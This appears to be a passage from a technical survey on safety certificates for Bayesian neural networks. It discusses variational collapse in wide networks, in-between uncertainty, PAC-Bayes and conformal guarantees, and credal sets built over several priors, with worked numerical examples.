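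### Wide networks that return to the prior

Coker and colleagues prove that some very wide networks get even the mean wrong, and their proof shows why adding hidden units increases the error.

The prior is itself a candidate for $q$. It has zero divergence from itself, and its average fit to the data stays bounded however wide the network is. The best $q$ must score at least as well as the prior. Even a perfect fit would improve the score by only a fixed amount, so the best $q$ can diverge from the prior by at most that amount. For two observations of −1 and 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and a prior output variance of 1, the limit is 200 nats at any network width.

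A wide network has to spread this budget over more weights. For one hidden layer of width $M$, an input $x$ with $D$ components and a prior mean of zero, Coker and colleagues show that

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_q[f^w(x)]\big| \ \le\ \frac{2}{3}\sqrt{\frac{1 + \lVert x\rVert^2/D}{M}}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big).$$

When the divergence is bounded, the mean prediction shrinks towards zero at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{M}$. The proof requires an odd activation function ($\varphi(-z) = -\varphi(z)$), such as the hyperbolic tangent. With a Gaussian likelihood, the whole output distribution then converges to the prior.

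The inequality greatly understates the problem at ordinary widths. With a budget of 200 nats and $\lVert x\rVert^2 = D$, it guarantees a mean within 0.01 of zero only when the network has at least about 350 million hidden units. But when Coker and colleagues trained networks on two observations of −1 and 1, the mean was within 0.01 of zero at widths above about 1,000. On two data sets about concrete, the error of the mean prediction also grew with width.

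*Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2021), an earlier version of the work, covered widths from 125 to 32,000. One of its data sets was the winning pace in 27 Olympic marathons. The mean approached zero as the networks widened, but the variance was still some way from the prior's at the largest width. In a separate test, wide ReLU networks also ignored the data. The later paper gives a counterexample showing that the theorem cannot extend to the ReLU in general, so the ReLU failures need another explanation, perhaps in the training.

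A certificate for a collapsed network is in effect a certificate for the prior, so the tool would compute nearly the same $P_{\text{safe}}$ if the designer had trained on different data, or on none. The designer can check for this by running the tool on the prior as well. If the two certificates agree closely, the designer should find out whether training changed the distribution at all before relying on either.

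### Confidence between clusters of data

Data often come in separate clusters, for instance when a vehicle has driven at low and high speeds but rarely in between. A good model should be less certain in the gap. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and independent Gaussian weights sometimes cannot be. If $r$ lies on the line segment between two inputs $p$ and $q$, then under certain conditions

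$$\mathrm{Var}[f^w(r)] \ \le\ \mathrm{Var}[f^w(p)] + \mathrm{Var}[f^w(q)].$$

One sufficient condition is that the segment passes through the origin and $r$ is closer to the origin than both endpoints.

Part of the reason is visible if we hold the first layer fixed. The output is then a sum over hidden units, and because the output weights $v_i$ and the offset $b$ are independent, their variances simply add:

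$$\mathrm{Var}[f^w(x)] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}[v_i]\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(a_i(x)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[b],$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the value entering unit $i$. Every term is a convex function of $x$, so the sum is convex and cannot rise to a peak between two low points. To be certain at the clusters and uncertain between them, the network needs weights whose errors cancel at the training data and nowhere else. That takes correlations, which MFVI has discarded.

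The inequality can force a certificate to be high. Suppose the output has a standard deviation of 0.1 at both clusters, and its mean at an input in the gap is 0.5 below a safety limit. The inequality limits the standard deviation at that input to at most 0.14. By a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, at least 92 per cent of the sampled networks are then safe there. If the exact posterior has the same mean at that input but a standard deviation of 1, and is roughly Gaussian, its probability of safety is only 69 per cent.

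A better prior cannot remove this limit, because the theorem applies to every independent Gaussian distribution over the weights, whichever prior, objective or optimiser produced it. The exact posterior is not restricted in this way. When Foong and colleagues trained networks of 50 hidden units on two clusters of points, HMC and the matching Gaussian process gave almost identical results, with much greater uncertainty in the gap between the clusters than at the data. MFVI and Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units, gave predictions that were as confident in the gap as at the data.

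A random test set can hide the fault. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, sorted standard regression data by one input at a time and kept the middle third for testing. MFVI had been among the best methods on random test sets, but on the gaps in two of the data sets, one about energy use and one about naval engines, it failed about as badly as ordinary training. The average log-likelihood of ordinary training on those gaps was dozens or hundreds of nats worse than that of the linearised Laplace approximation.

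Greater depth helps in principle. Foong and colleagues proved that with two hidden layers, independent weights can match any continuous mean and variance functions as closely as desired, provided the layers are wide enough. However, training does not reliably find these solutions, and the deeper networks they tested showed similar overconfidence. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) gives a more optimistic account, with emphasis on the conditions of the one-layer theorem. In its experiments, a network with three hidden layers of 100 units became noticeably less certain in the gap, though not as much as HMC.

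Another remedy is to keep some of the correlations. In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, Toure and Stephens (2026) write each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices with independent Gaussian entries, which makes the weights correlated. Their networks detected unfamiliar inputs better than MFVI did. Nobody seems to have certified such a network, but the box algorithm should still work if it draws its boxes around the entries of the thin matrices, because the product formula for probability holds for those entries.

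Errors in the inference and the prior can also offset each other. Foong and colleagues note that a standard Gaussian prior on a network with four hidden layers of 50 units gives the output a prior standard deviation of about 1,000, which is unreasonably large for normalised data. They allow that such a prior, combined with poor inference, might still give useful uncertainty estimates, though these would have little relation to the exact posterior. In that case, replacing only the prior or only the inference method could make the certificates worse.

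### Certificates compared by inference method

In 2019, Cardelli and colleagues made the cleanest comparison of inference methods, because their HMC and variational networks shared the same priors. They estimated, to within 0.075, the probability that some change to an image would alter a sampled network's output. In one test, a verification tool searched all changes to a small patch of a handwritten digit. As the allowed change grew, the estimated robustness fell gradually for HMC and somewhat less markedly for variational inference. For dropout, it fell almost immediately from 1 to 0, as it would for a single ordinary network.

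In attacks on 50 images from the full MNIST set, the robustness estimates for HMC clustered around the middle of the range, while those for the other two methods, especially dropout, lay closer to 0 or 1. HMC was relatively more robust to strong attacks. It also had the highest estimated robustness on traffic signs, although its accuracy was sometimes lower.

These results show that the inference method can change $P_{\text{safe}}$ a great deal under a fixed prior, but HMC probably did not represent the exact posterior. Each new sample came from a simulated trajectory of only five steps of size 0.01. If the simulation used the usual unit masses, each trajectory moved a weight by about 0.05, while the prior standard deviation in the fully connected layers was 1. A chain that moves this slowly needs hundreds of samples to explore even one poorly constrained weight. The MNIST network's accuracy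 was also low for that data set, at about 87 per cent.

A ranking of methods by their certified bounds partly reflects how narrow their distributions are. Tests on MNIST in 2024 compared three ways to fit independent Gaussians to a network with 100 hidden units: Bayes by Backprop and two newer methods, VOGN and NoisyAdam. Bayes by Backprop consistently had the lowest certified $P_{\text{safe}}$, probably because its posterior was wider and the tool therefore had to pass wider boxes through the network. Its true $P_{\text{safe}}$ may also have been lower, but this cannot be determined from the bounds. A method that wrongly shrank every standard deviation would do well in such a comparison.

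The choice of likelihood affected the certified values more than the choice among the three methods. With the standard likelihood, the certified values were low even for pixel changes of 0.001. With the robust likelihood, which also counts the worst image near each training image, the tool could still prove useful bounds for changes of 0.1.

On the aircraft collision-avoidance task, Wicker and colleagues compared HMC with VOGN on networks with one hidden layer of 125 units. They computed lower bounds on the averaged probability of the correct advisory, and HMC had the higher average bound. But the prior variance was 2.5 for HMC and 0.5 for VOGN, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the inference method from that of the prior. The verification also differed, because HMC samples need no weight boxes.

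The average gap between the upper and lower bounds was 0.11 for HMC and 0.08 for VOGN, although HMC's exact points might be expected to give tighter bounds than VOGN's boxes. A few inputs caused most of the difference. The largest gap was 0.72 for HMC and about 0.16 for VOGN. Wicker and colleagues suggest that HMC is more uncertain where data are scarce. They also see HMC's larger average gap as support for earlier reports that HMC networks resist attack, but those reports include the experiments whose code Feng and colleagues later corrected.

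The order was reversed in the puck study, where the variational posterior's average bound under the learned policies was nearly twice that of HMC. The priors differed there too, as did the policies. Neither method consistently gives higher certificates in the published results, so a designer cannot assume that the more accurate one will give a higher or a lower certificate.

### Errors from a finite number of samples

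Even if $q$ were exact, most systems would only estimate its averaged prediction from a limited number of sampled networks. A certificate that holds for the full average can fail for this estimate. Suppose the averaged probability of the correct one of two classes is 0.55, and individual networks vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.3. If a system draws 30 new networks for each decision, their average has a standard deviation of 0.055, so the system chooses the wrong class about 18 per cent of the time. With 1,000 networks, it would do so less than once in a million decisions.

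Denoodt and Hess (2026), in *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?*, replace the fixed number of samples with a rule that stops sampling once a confidence interval favours one class. They take the intervals from a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true average at once with 95 per cent probability, however long the sampling continues. If an ordinary 95 per cent interval were recomputed after each sample instead, every check would add another chance of error, and the overall error rate could exceed 5 per cent.

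The system can then stop as soon as the intervals answer its question:

- To choose a class, it stops when the lower limit for the leading class is above the upper limit for every other class.
- To report probabilities, it stops when every estimate is within a chosen distance of both its limits.
- To apply a threshold, such as requiring 80 per cent confidence before acting, it stops when one class's lower limit reaches the threshold or every upper limit is below it.

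They tested the first rule on 1,000 images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using a Laplace approximation and at most 200 samples per image. The rule reached a decision for 89.9 per cent of the images, and all of these decisions agreed with the average of 1,000 separate samples. Including the unresolved images, agreement was 99.8 per cent. The rule used 48.6 samples per image on average, and no more than 24 for half the images. Using the same number of samples for every image would have required 136 per image to agree as often.

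These rules apply to one input at a time, but the same statistics can cover a whole input region. For each sampled network, a tool for ordinary networks can compute a lower limit on the probability of the correct class anywhere in $A$. The expected value of these limits is a lower bound on the averaged prediction throughout $A$. If 1,000 independent samples have an average limit of 0.81, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of numbers between 0 and 1, implies with 99.9 per cent confidence that the averaged prediction is at least 0.75 throughout $A$. This method needs no weight boxes, so it avoids the problem of captured mass.

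The samples must be independent, but successive HMC samples are correlated. If the correlation between neighbouring samples is 0.9 and decays geometrically, 1,000 samples give an estimate about as precise as 53 independent ones would. Worse, a chain may miss an important region of the posterior entirely. Coker and colleagues warn that sampling methods generally fail to explore a neural network's posterior fully in a practical amount of time, and no confidence interval can account for networks that the chain had no realistic chance of visiting.

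Stopping rules limit the error in estimating the average under $q$, but not the error from using $q$ in place of the exact posterior. In the CIFAR-100 test, Denoodt and Hess chose the prior by its predictive performance on 1,000 held-out images, which gave a standard deviation of about 0.0018 for every weight. A prior ten times as wide would have given a different $q$ and perhaps different decisions, with the same 95 per cent guarantee. In the linear example with 1,000 weights, drawing more samples from the MFVI posterior would bring the estimate of $P_{\text{safe}}$ closer to 0.383, but the exact value is 0.888.

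## Guarantees that stay valid under a bad prior

PAC-Bayes certificates and conformal prediction compare the network's outputs with the right answers on labelled data, and they stay valid under a bad prior. A bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ involves no such comparison, so it cannot correct for a bad prior. The PAC-Bayes and conformal guarantees are weaker, though, because they only cover an error rate averaged over future inputs.

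### The PAC-Bayes bound

A PAC-Bayes certificate covers a randomised classifier, which draws fresh weights from $q(w)$ for every prediction. Its true risk $L(q)$ is the probability that it misclassifies a new example. Its empirical risk $\hat L(q)$ is its average error rate on $n$ labelled examples. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, state the bound as follows. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the $n$ examples,

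$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L(q)\,\|\,L(q)\big) \ \le\ \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{n} \quad \text{for every } q \text{ at once.}$$

On the left, $\mathrm{kl}(a\|b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$ measures how far apart two error rates are. On the right, $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ is the divergence of the weight distribution from the prior, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the examples are unrepresentative. The certificate is the largest $L(q)$ that satisfies the inequality. The examples must be drawn independently from the same distribution as future inputs.

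With $n = 60{,}000$, $\delta = 0.025$ and an empirical risk of 0.02, the logarithm is 9.9, which is small compared with a typical divergence.

| $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ | Right-hand side | Certified true error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00016 | 0.023 |
| 300 | 0.0052 | 0.038 |
| 3,000 | 0.050 | 0.099 |
| 30,000 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The bound holds for every $q(w)$ at once, even those far from the Bayesian posterior. The designer can therefore use a mean-field approximation or a tempered posterior, and can pick the temperature after looking at the data.

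The empirical risk also reveals the kind of error that made $P_{\text{safe}}$ misleading in the linear example under the over-tight prior $a = 100$. An output counts as an error here if it misses its target by more than 0.5. On ten training copies of $x$, all with target 1, that same posterior has an empirical risk of 0.99999, so its certified error is practically 1.

### Why the prior has to come first

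For one fixed network $w$, the empirical error is an average of $n$ independent results, so it is usually close to the true error. The average of $e^{n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat L(w)\|L(w))}$ over all possible data sets is at most $2\sqrt n$. This limit still holds after averaging over networks drawn from $p(w)$, provided $p(w)$ is the same for every data set. By Markov's inequality, the average over $p(w)$ then exceeds $2\sqrt n/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. Switching from $p(w)$ to $q(w)$ adds the term $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$, and the bound follows. If the designer picks the prior after seeing the data, the averaging step fails because $p(w)$ then changes with the data.

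A designer could cheat by training a network to memorise all 60,000 labels, then declaring a "prior" with all its probability on that network and setting $q = p$. The divergence and the empirical risk would both be zero, and the formula would give a certified error below 0.02 per cent, even though the network might do no better than chance on new images.

Dziugaite and Roy note in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) that the prior may depend on the data distribution, but not on the sample. A designer may also prepare $K$ priors in advance and keep the best, which adds $\ln K$ to the numerator of the bound. Trying seven prior widths, for example, adds about 2 nats.

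### The price of a poor prior

For independent Gaussians, each weight adds

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\ln\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_q^2} + \frac{(\mu_q-\mu_p)^2}{\sigma_p^2} + \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_p^2} - 1\right]$$

to the divergence, where the subscripts mark the means and standard deviations of the prior and of $q$. A prior with the right mean but ten times the right standard deviation adds 1.8 nats per weight. For the toy image classifier with 79,510 weights, that makes about 144,000 nats, and the certified error in the example above rises to 0.92. Guessing among ten classes gives 0.9. Researchers call such a bound vacuous: it is true, but it rules out nothing of interest.

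The prior's centre matters as much. Suppose the prior and $q$ both have standard deviation 0.05 for every weight. The certified error is about 0.07 if training moved each mean by 0.01, and 0.53 if it moved each by 0.05.

Tempering also makes the certificate worse, even when it improves the network's accuracy. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained a fully connected MNIST network with 600 units per hidden layer, using priors centred on random initial weights. Training on an objective derived from the bound gave a test error of 9.2 per cent and a certified error of 31.6 per cent. Bayes by Backprop, with its KL term multiplied by 0.1 or less, gave a test error of 2.9 per cent but a certified error of 55.2 per cent. Reducing the weight on the KL term lets the network's weights move further from the prior, and the bound increases with that distance. Cooling can inflate $P_{\text{safe}}$ without any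 such penalty, but it improves this bound only if it lowers empirical risk enough to offset the larger KL divergence.

### Learning the prior from part of the data

Langford and Caruana computed bounds of this type for neural networks in 2001. Dziugaite and Roy revived the idea in 2017 by minimising a version of the bound with gradient descent, and got non-vacuous certificates for networks with more weights than training examples. The prior was still the obstacle, since random initial weights are far from the weights of any trained network.

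The remedy came from work on simpler models, where researchers had been training priors on data since 2007. The designer splits the data, trains the prior on one part, and evaluates the bound on the other. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) gives the resulting bound, which is the same inequality with the learned prior in place of $p(w)$ and the size of the second part in place of $n$. The final distribution $q(w)$ can still use all the data. In 2018, Dziugaite and Roy instead reused the full data set to train the prior, with a method that limits the influence of any single example, and added a correction to the bound.

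Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues took the simple approach of training the prior on half of MNIST. For comparison with ordinary practice, the last column of the table gives the standard test-set bound, $\mathrm{kl}(\text{test error}\,\|\,L) \le \ln(1/\delta)/n$, which I computed for the 10,000 test images with $\delta = 0.025$.

| Network | Prior | Certified error | Test error | Test-set bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
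| Fully connected | Random | 31.6% | 9.2% | 10.0% |
| Fully connected | Learned | 2.8% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Convolutional | Random | 21.7% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Convolutional | Learned | 1.6% | 1.0% | 1.3% |

The learned priors brought the certificates close to the test-set bounds, but most of the learning happened while training the prior. In the fully connected network, the mean of the learned prior already had a test error of 2.0 per cent, the same as the final classifier. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) objects that such a bound may explain nothing beyond the prior's good performance on held-out data. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) similarly complains that held-out bounds show that a network generalises without explaining why. These are good objections if the aim is a theory of learning, but an engineer who only needs a valid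 bound can use whichever is tighter.

### Tightness results since 2025

In *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) returned to priors that use no data. They argue that using a learned prior on CIFAR-10 amounts to a more complicated train-test split, because the posterior barely moves from the prior.

Part of the looseness in earlier work came from algebra. The inequality has no closed-form solution for $L(q)$, so researchers trained networks on simpler formulas that overstate it. With $K$ for the right-hand side, one of the new formulas is

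$$L(q) \le \hat L(q) + K + \sqrt{2\hat L(q)K}.$$

In the example with a divergence of 3,000, this gives 0.115, compared with 0.178 from the classic formula, 0.137 from the one Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues favoured, and 0.099 from the exact solution. García-Pérez and colleagues also showed how to differentiate the exact solution, so training can minimise it directly.

On MNIST, their best certified error was 31.5 per cent, barely below the 31.6 per cent from five years earlier. On CIFAR-10, they certified an error of 73.8 per cent for a network of 9,946 weights. The training error of that randomised classifier was at most 58.7 per cent, and if its test error were the same, a bound computed from 10,000 test images would be about 60 per cent. For a five-layer network, only the exact gradient gave a certificate below 90 per cent. They attribute the loose bounds to the KL term, which grows with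 the number of weights even when the network effectively uses few of them, and they concede that such bounds remain much weaker than estimates from a test set.

Foong and colleagues (2021) found in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* that the sharpest test-set bounds gave better guarantees than the PAC-Bayes bounds they considered, even with about 30 data points. PAC-Bayes ought to have its greatest advantage on small data sets, where holding out test examples hurts training most.

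A different kind of prior has worked better on large models. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) certifies language models that classify other models' responses as safe or unsafe. The method freezes a pretrained judge, fine-tunes a tiny add-on, and compresses the add-on into a short bit string. The prior favours short descriptions, assigning a $k$-bit add-on a probability of roughly $2^{-k}$. Because this prior gives positive probability to single networks, the certificate can cover one deterministic judge. An 80-bit add-on has a divergence of at most 63 nats, including the term for encoding its length.

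With 792 training examples, one judge had a test error of 20.4 per cent and a certified error of 39.4 per cent. With 300,567 examples, the figures were 21.3 and 22.6 per cent. Standard fine-tuning add-ons, which took 0.8 to 28 million bits on the larger data set, gave vacuous bounds in every case. Lamb and colleagues also compared their certificates with held-out bounds. The PAC-Bayes bound was tighter when they held out very little data, but on the two smallest data sets the held-out bound was tighter once they held out about 10 per cent.

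### Certificates that include an attack

The loss in a PAC-Bayes bound can count an error whenever a sampled network violates its specification anywhere in a box around the example, instead of counting only misclassifications. The true risk is then one minus the average $P_{\text{safe}}$ over the boxes around future inputs, and the bound holds under any prior fixed before seeing the training data. A verification tool would have to check the sampled networks on every training example, with each failed proof counted as an error.

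Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, put an attack into the loss of a simpler model. An adversary may move each input by a distance of up to $\eta$. In linear regression the worst move has a formula, and the loss becomes

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\big(|y - w^\top x| + \eta\lVert w\rVert\big)^2$$

plus a constant, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. They build a "robust posterior" from this loss and the usual Gaussian prior, then bound its average loss on future attacked data.

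These certificates do not hold for every prior. Squared error has no upper limit, so the standard bound doesn't apply, and the replacement requires a truly linear relationship and a sufficiently small prior variance $\tau^2$. Sabanayagam and colleagues plotted certificates only for $\tau^2 = 0.01$, on synthetic data, but their formulas show how the certificates change with the prior. Without an attack, the bound contains the term

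$$\frac{1 + (d-1)c + \rho^2\lVert w^*\rVert^2/\sigma^2}{2(1-c)}, \qquad c = \frac{\tau^2\rho^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of weights, $\rho^2$ the mean squared length of the inputs and $w^*$ the true weight vector. The other terms are never negative, so no amount of data can bring the certificate below this one. With an attack, $c$ becomes $2\tau^2(\rho^2+\eta^2)/\sigma^2$ and the numerator doubles. The table uses their synthetic settings ($d = 5$, $\sigma^2 = 1/9$, $\lVert w^*\rVert^2 = 0.5$), with $\rho^2 = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$ assumed.

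| Prior variance | Lowest possible certificate, no attack | Lowest possible certificate, attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.2 | 7.6 |
| 0.05 | 6.6 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 45.5 | No certificate |

For comparison, someone who knew $w^*$ exactly would have an average loss of 0.5 without an attack, leaving out the constant. The measured losses depend far less on the prior. On an abalone data set, the robust posterior's loss under attack was 1.217 or 1.218 at all three prior variances that Sabanayagam and colleagues tried, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.11.

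Their certificate for the ordinary posterior under attack is also restricted by a term with the denominator $\sigma^2 - 2n\eta^2\tau^2$, because the derivation fails once this denominator reaches zero. With $\tau^2 = 0.01$ and the other settings above, that happens at 556 training examples. The certificate for the robust posterior has no such term if the attack at test time is as strong as the one assumed in training.

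### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a layer on top of a finished Bayesian network and replaces its single answer with a set of answers. Lamb and colleagues group it with the methods that get their guarantees by calibration on held-out data. In classification, the simplest version works like this:

1. Set aside $m$ labelled examples that played no part in training, and freeze the network.
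2. Give each example the score $1 - \bar p(y_i \mid x_i)$, where $\bar p$ is the averaged probability of the correct class. A high score means that the right answer surprised the network.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position $(m+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, as the threshold. Here $\alpha$ is the tolerated miss rate.
4. For a new input, output every class whose own score, one minus its averaged probability, is no higher than the threshold.

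With 999 calibration examples and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is the 950th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.2. The three sampled networks gave the photograph an average probability of 0.7 for "speed-limit sign" and 0.3 for "warning sign", so its set would include both labels. With a threshold of 0.4, the set would include only "speed-limit sign".

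The set contains the correct answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$ if the new example comes from the same source as the calibration examples. Its score is then equally likely to take any position among the $m+1$ scores, so it exceeds the threshold with probability at most $\alpha$. This holds for any prior, likelihood or inference method. The probability also averages over the choice of calibration examples. For one particular set of 999, the actual coverage is typically within about 0.7 percentage points of 95 per cent.

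The linear example shows the effect of a bad prior. Suppose every training and calibration point is a copy of $x$ with target 1, and the score is the distance between the target and the posterior mean, divided by the posterior standard deviation.

| Prior | Posterior mean | Central 95% of the posterior | Conformal interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 1$ | 0.909 | 0.32 to 1.50 | 0.82 to 1.00 |
| $a = 100$ | 0.091 | −0.10 to 0.28 | −0.82 to 1.00 |

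Under the tight prior, the posterior's own interval misses the true value of 1 by a wide margin. Calibration widens it to 9.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean, just enough to include the true value. The conformal interval is valid under both priors but ten times as wide under the tight one. In classification, a network whose prior kept it from learning might give each of ten classes a probability of 0.1. Its prediction sets would then contain all ten classes, so they would include the correct class but not help the user narrow the options.

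### Averages over future data

A network with a certified error of 0.038 can still fail on every input in some region $A$. If a fraction $r$ of future inputs falls in $A$, the error rate there can be as high as $0.038/r$. For a region that receives 10 per cent of the inputs, the limit is 38 per cent, and for one that receives less than 3.8 per cent, the certificate sets no limit. The box around a single photograph receives practically no inputs, so only a worst-case bound over the box can rule out an adversarial example inside it.

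Conformal coverage is also an average. If rare road signs make up a tenth of the data, a system that covers 99 per cent of common signs and 59 per cent of rare ones still has an overall coverage of 95 per cent.

Both guarantees also require future data to resemble the calibration or certification data. If 5 per cent of inputs start to come from a new source, the certified error of 0.038 can rise to as much as 0.086, and 95 per cent coverage can fall to about 90 per cent. Under a complete change, such as the covariate shift that hurt Bayesian averages on corrupted images, neither guarantee applies. For their safety judges, Lamb and colleagues count a new system prompt or a change in users' prompts as a new distribution, which requires a new certificate. If the add-on stays the same, recomputing the certificate takes one pass over a fresh labelled sample, but someone first has to notice that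 the data have changed.

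## Certificates that cover a range of priors

PAC-Bayes and conformal guarantees hold under any prior, but they cover only an average over future inputs. For a claim about a particular region, a designer can keep the posterior certificate and calculate how much lower it could be under other priors that seem equally reasonable.

### A bound on the odds of safety

Let $p(w)$ be the chosen prior and $p'(w)$ another prior whose density is nowhere more than $c$ times higher or lower:

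$$\frac{1}{c} \le \frac{p'(w)}{p(w)} \le c \quad \text{for every } w.$$

The posterior odds of safety are the probability of the safe weights $H$ divided by the probability of the unsafe weights $\bar H$. The evidence cancels in this ratio. Under $p'$, the integral over the safe weights is at least $1/c$ times its old value, and the integral over the unsafe weights is at most $c$ times its old value, so

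$$\frac{\int_H p(D \mid w)\,p'(w)\,dw}{\int_{\bar H} p(D \mid w)\,p'(w)\,dw} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{c^2}\cdot\frac{\int_H p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,dw}{\int_{\bar H} p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,dw}.$$

A certified probability of 0.98 means odds of 49 to 1. If another prior is within a factor of $c = 2$ of the original, the odds under it are at least 12.25 to 1, or a probability of at least 0.92. With $c = 10$, the odds are at least 0.49 to 1, which guarantees a probability of only 0.33. To guarantee 0.98 under every prior within a factor of 10, the original certificate would need odds of 4,900 to 1, or a probability of 0.9998.

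This bound covers priors of any shape and requires no retraining. However, it relies on Bayes' rule, so the 0.98 has to hold for the exact posterior. A certificate for a variational approximation works here only if the approximation error is also bounded.

### Why the bound fails in weight space

Even a tiny change to a Gaussian prior violates the condition in a large network. If the network has a million weights and the designer increases the prior's standard deviation by 1 per cent, the density at zero falls by a factor of $1.01^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about $e^{9{,}950}$. Far from zero, the wider prior has the higher density, by a factor that grows without limit, so no finite $c$ works.

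Yet the two priors express almost the same belief about functions. In a ReLU network with four weight matrices and no bias terms, multiplying every weight by 1.01 multiplies the output by only about 1.04. Increasing the standard deviation of a Gaussian prior over a single output by 1 per cent changes its density by at most 16 per cent within four standard deviations of the mean. Priors over functions therefore suit this comparison better, although the density ratio is still unbounded in the tails.

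The extreme ratios might not matter if they affected safe and unsafe networks equally. With $r(w) = p'(w)/p(w)$, the exact relation is

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}[r(w) \mid w \text{ safe}]}{\mathbb{E}[r(w) \mid w \text{ unsafe}]},$$

where both averages use the original posterior. For Gaussian priors, $r$ depends only on the length of the weight vector. If safe and unsafe networks have the same lengths, widening the prior changes nothing. But suppose all the safe networks have the typical length under the original prior, and all the unsafe ones have a squared length 0.1 per cent greater. Widening the prior by 1 per cent then favours the unsafe networks by a factor of about 19,000, and the probability of safety falls from 0.98 to 0.003.

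A designer can't easily check this by reweighting existing posterior samples. Across draws from the original prior, $\log r$ has a standard deviation of about 14, so one or two samples out of hundreds would carry nearly all the weight. Retraining the network under each prior is more direct.

### Credal Bayesian networks

*Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (Caprio, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a general method. The designer picks a few priors and a few likelihoods and computes a posterior for every pair, so five priors and two likelihoods give ten posteriors. The method then uses the credal set, which contains all mixtures of these posteriors. An event's lower and upper probabilities are its smallest and largest probabilities in the set.

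The set contains infinitely many distributions, but checking the original few is enough. Take a prior that mixes $p_1$ and $p_2$ in proportions $\beta$ and $1-\beta$, and let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be the evidence under each. Bayes' rule gives

$$\mathrm{Prob}_\beta(H \mid D) = \frac{\beta Z_1\, \mathrm{Prob}_1(H \mid D) + (1-\beta) Z_2\, \mathrm{Prob}_2(H \mid D)}{\beta Z_1 + (1-\beta) Z_2}.$$

This is a weighted average, so it can't be lower than the smaller of the two probabilities. A verification tool could therefore bound $P_{\text{safe}}$ for each posterior and report the lowest bound. Caprio and colleagues approximate the posteriors by variational inference, so the result would cover the fitted distributions rather than the exact posteriors, with all the errors that MFVI can introduce.

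The same principle applies to decisions. If one posterior gives "speed-limit sign" a probability of 0.7 and another gives it 0.55, its lower probability is 0.55, and the lower probability of "warning sign" is 0.3. The system can choose the class with the highest lower probability, or output a set of classes when the posteriors differ too much. Caprio and colleagues tested the method on motion prediction for self-driving cars and on blood glucose control for an artificial pancreas. They reported better results than with an ensemble of Bayesian networks.

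In the linear example, when the true output was unsafe, $P_{\text{safe}}$ ranged from 0.060 under the loose prior $a = 0.1$ to a false 0.99999 under the tight prior $a = 100$. A designer who reported the lowest value would not have certified the unsafe system.

The lowest probability can also be needlessly pessimistic. If the specification is reversed, so that only outputs above 0.5 are safe and the true output is safe, the prior $a = 1$ gives a probability of 0.913, but $a = 100$ lowers the lower probability to 0.00001. The data favour $a = 1$ by a factor of 19, but this does not affect the lower probability. It does affect a hierarchical model, which puts a prior on the choice of prior and gives 0.87 when the two priors start with equal weight. Caprio and colleagues prefer credal sets on philosophical grounds, because a hierarchical model again requires a single prior at the top. For a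 safety certificate, the choice between the two approaches depends on whether the designer trusts the data enough to discount a bad prior. A designer can reasonably do so in a region full of training data but not in one with none.

### Results with ten priors

Caprio and colleagues list no prior settings, and their code repository is empty. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) therefore chose their own ten zero-mean Gaussian priors for *probly*, a software library and benchmark for uncertainty methods. On CIFAR-10 the standard deviations were 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.3, 0.45, 0.7, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they ranged from 0.01 to 0.15. The researchers fitted a mean-field posterior under each prior, averaged 20 networks sampled from each posterior, and formed the credal set from the ten averages.

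One of their tests measures whether a method is more uncertain about images from an unfamiliar data set. The score is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty value than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | CIFAR-10, similar images | CIFAR-10, very different images | ImageNet, similar images | ImageNet, very different images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
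| One ordinary network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| One Bayesian network | 0.828 | 0.835 | 0.748 | 0.778 |
| Credal set from ten priors | 0.872 | 0.898 | 0.800 | 0.823 |
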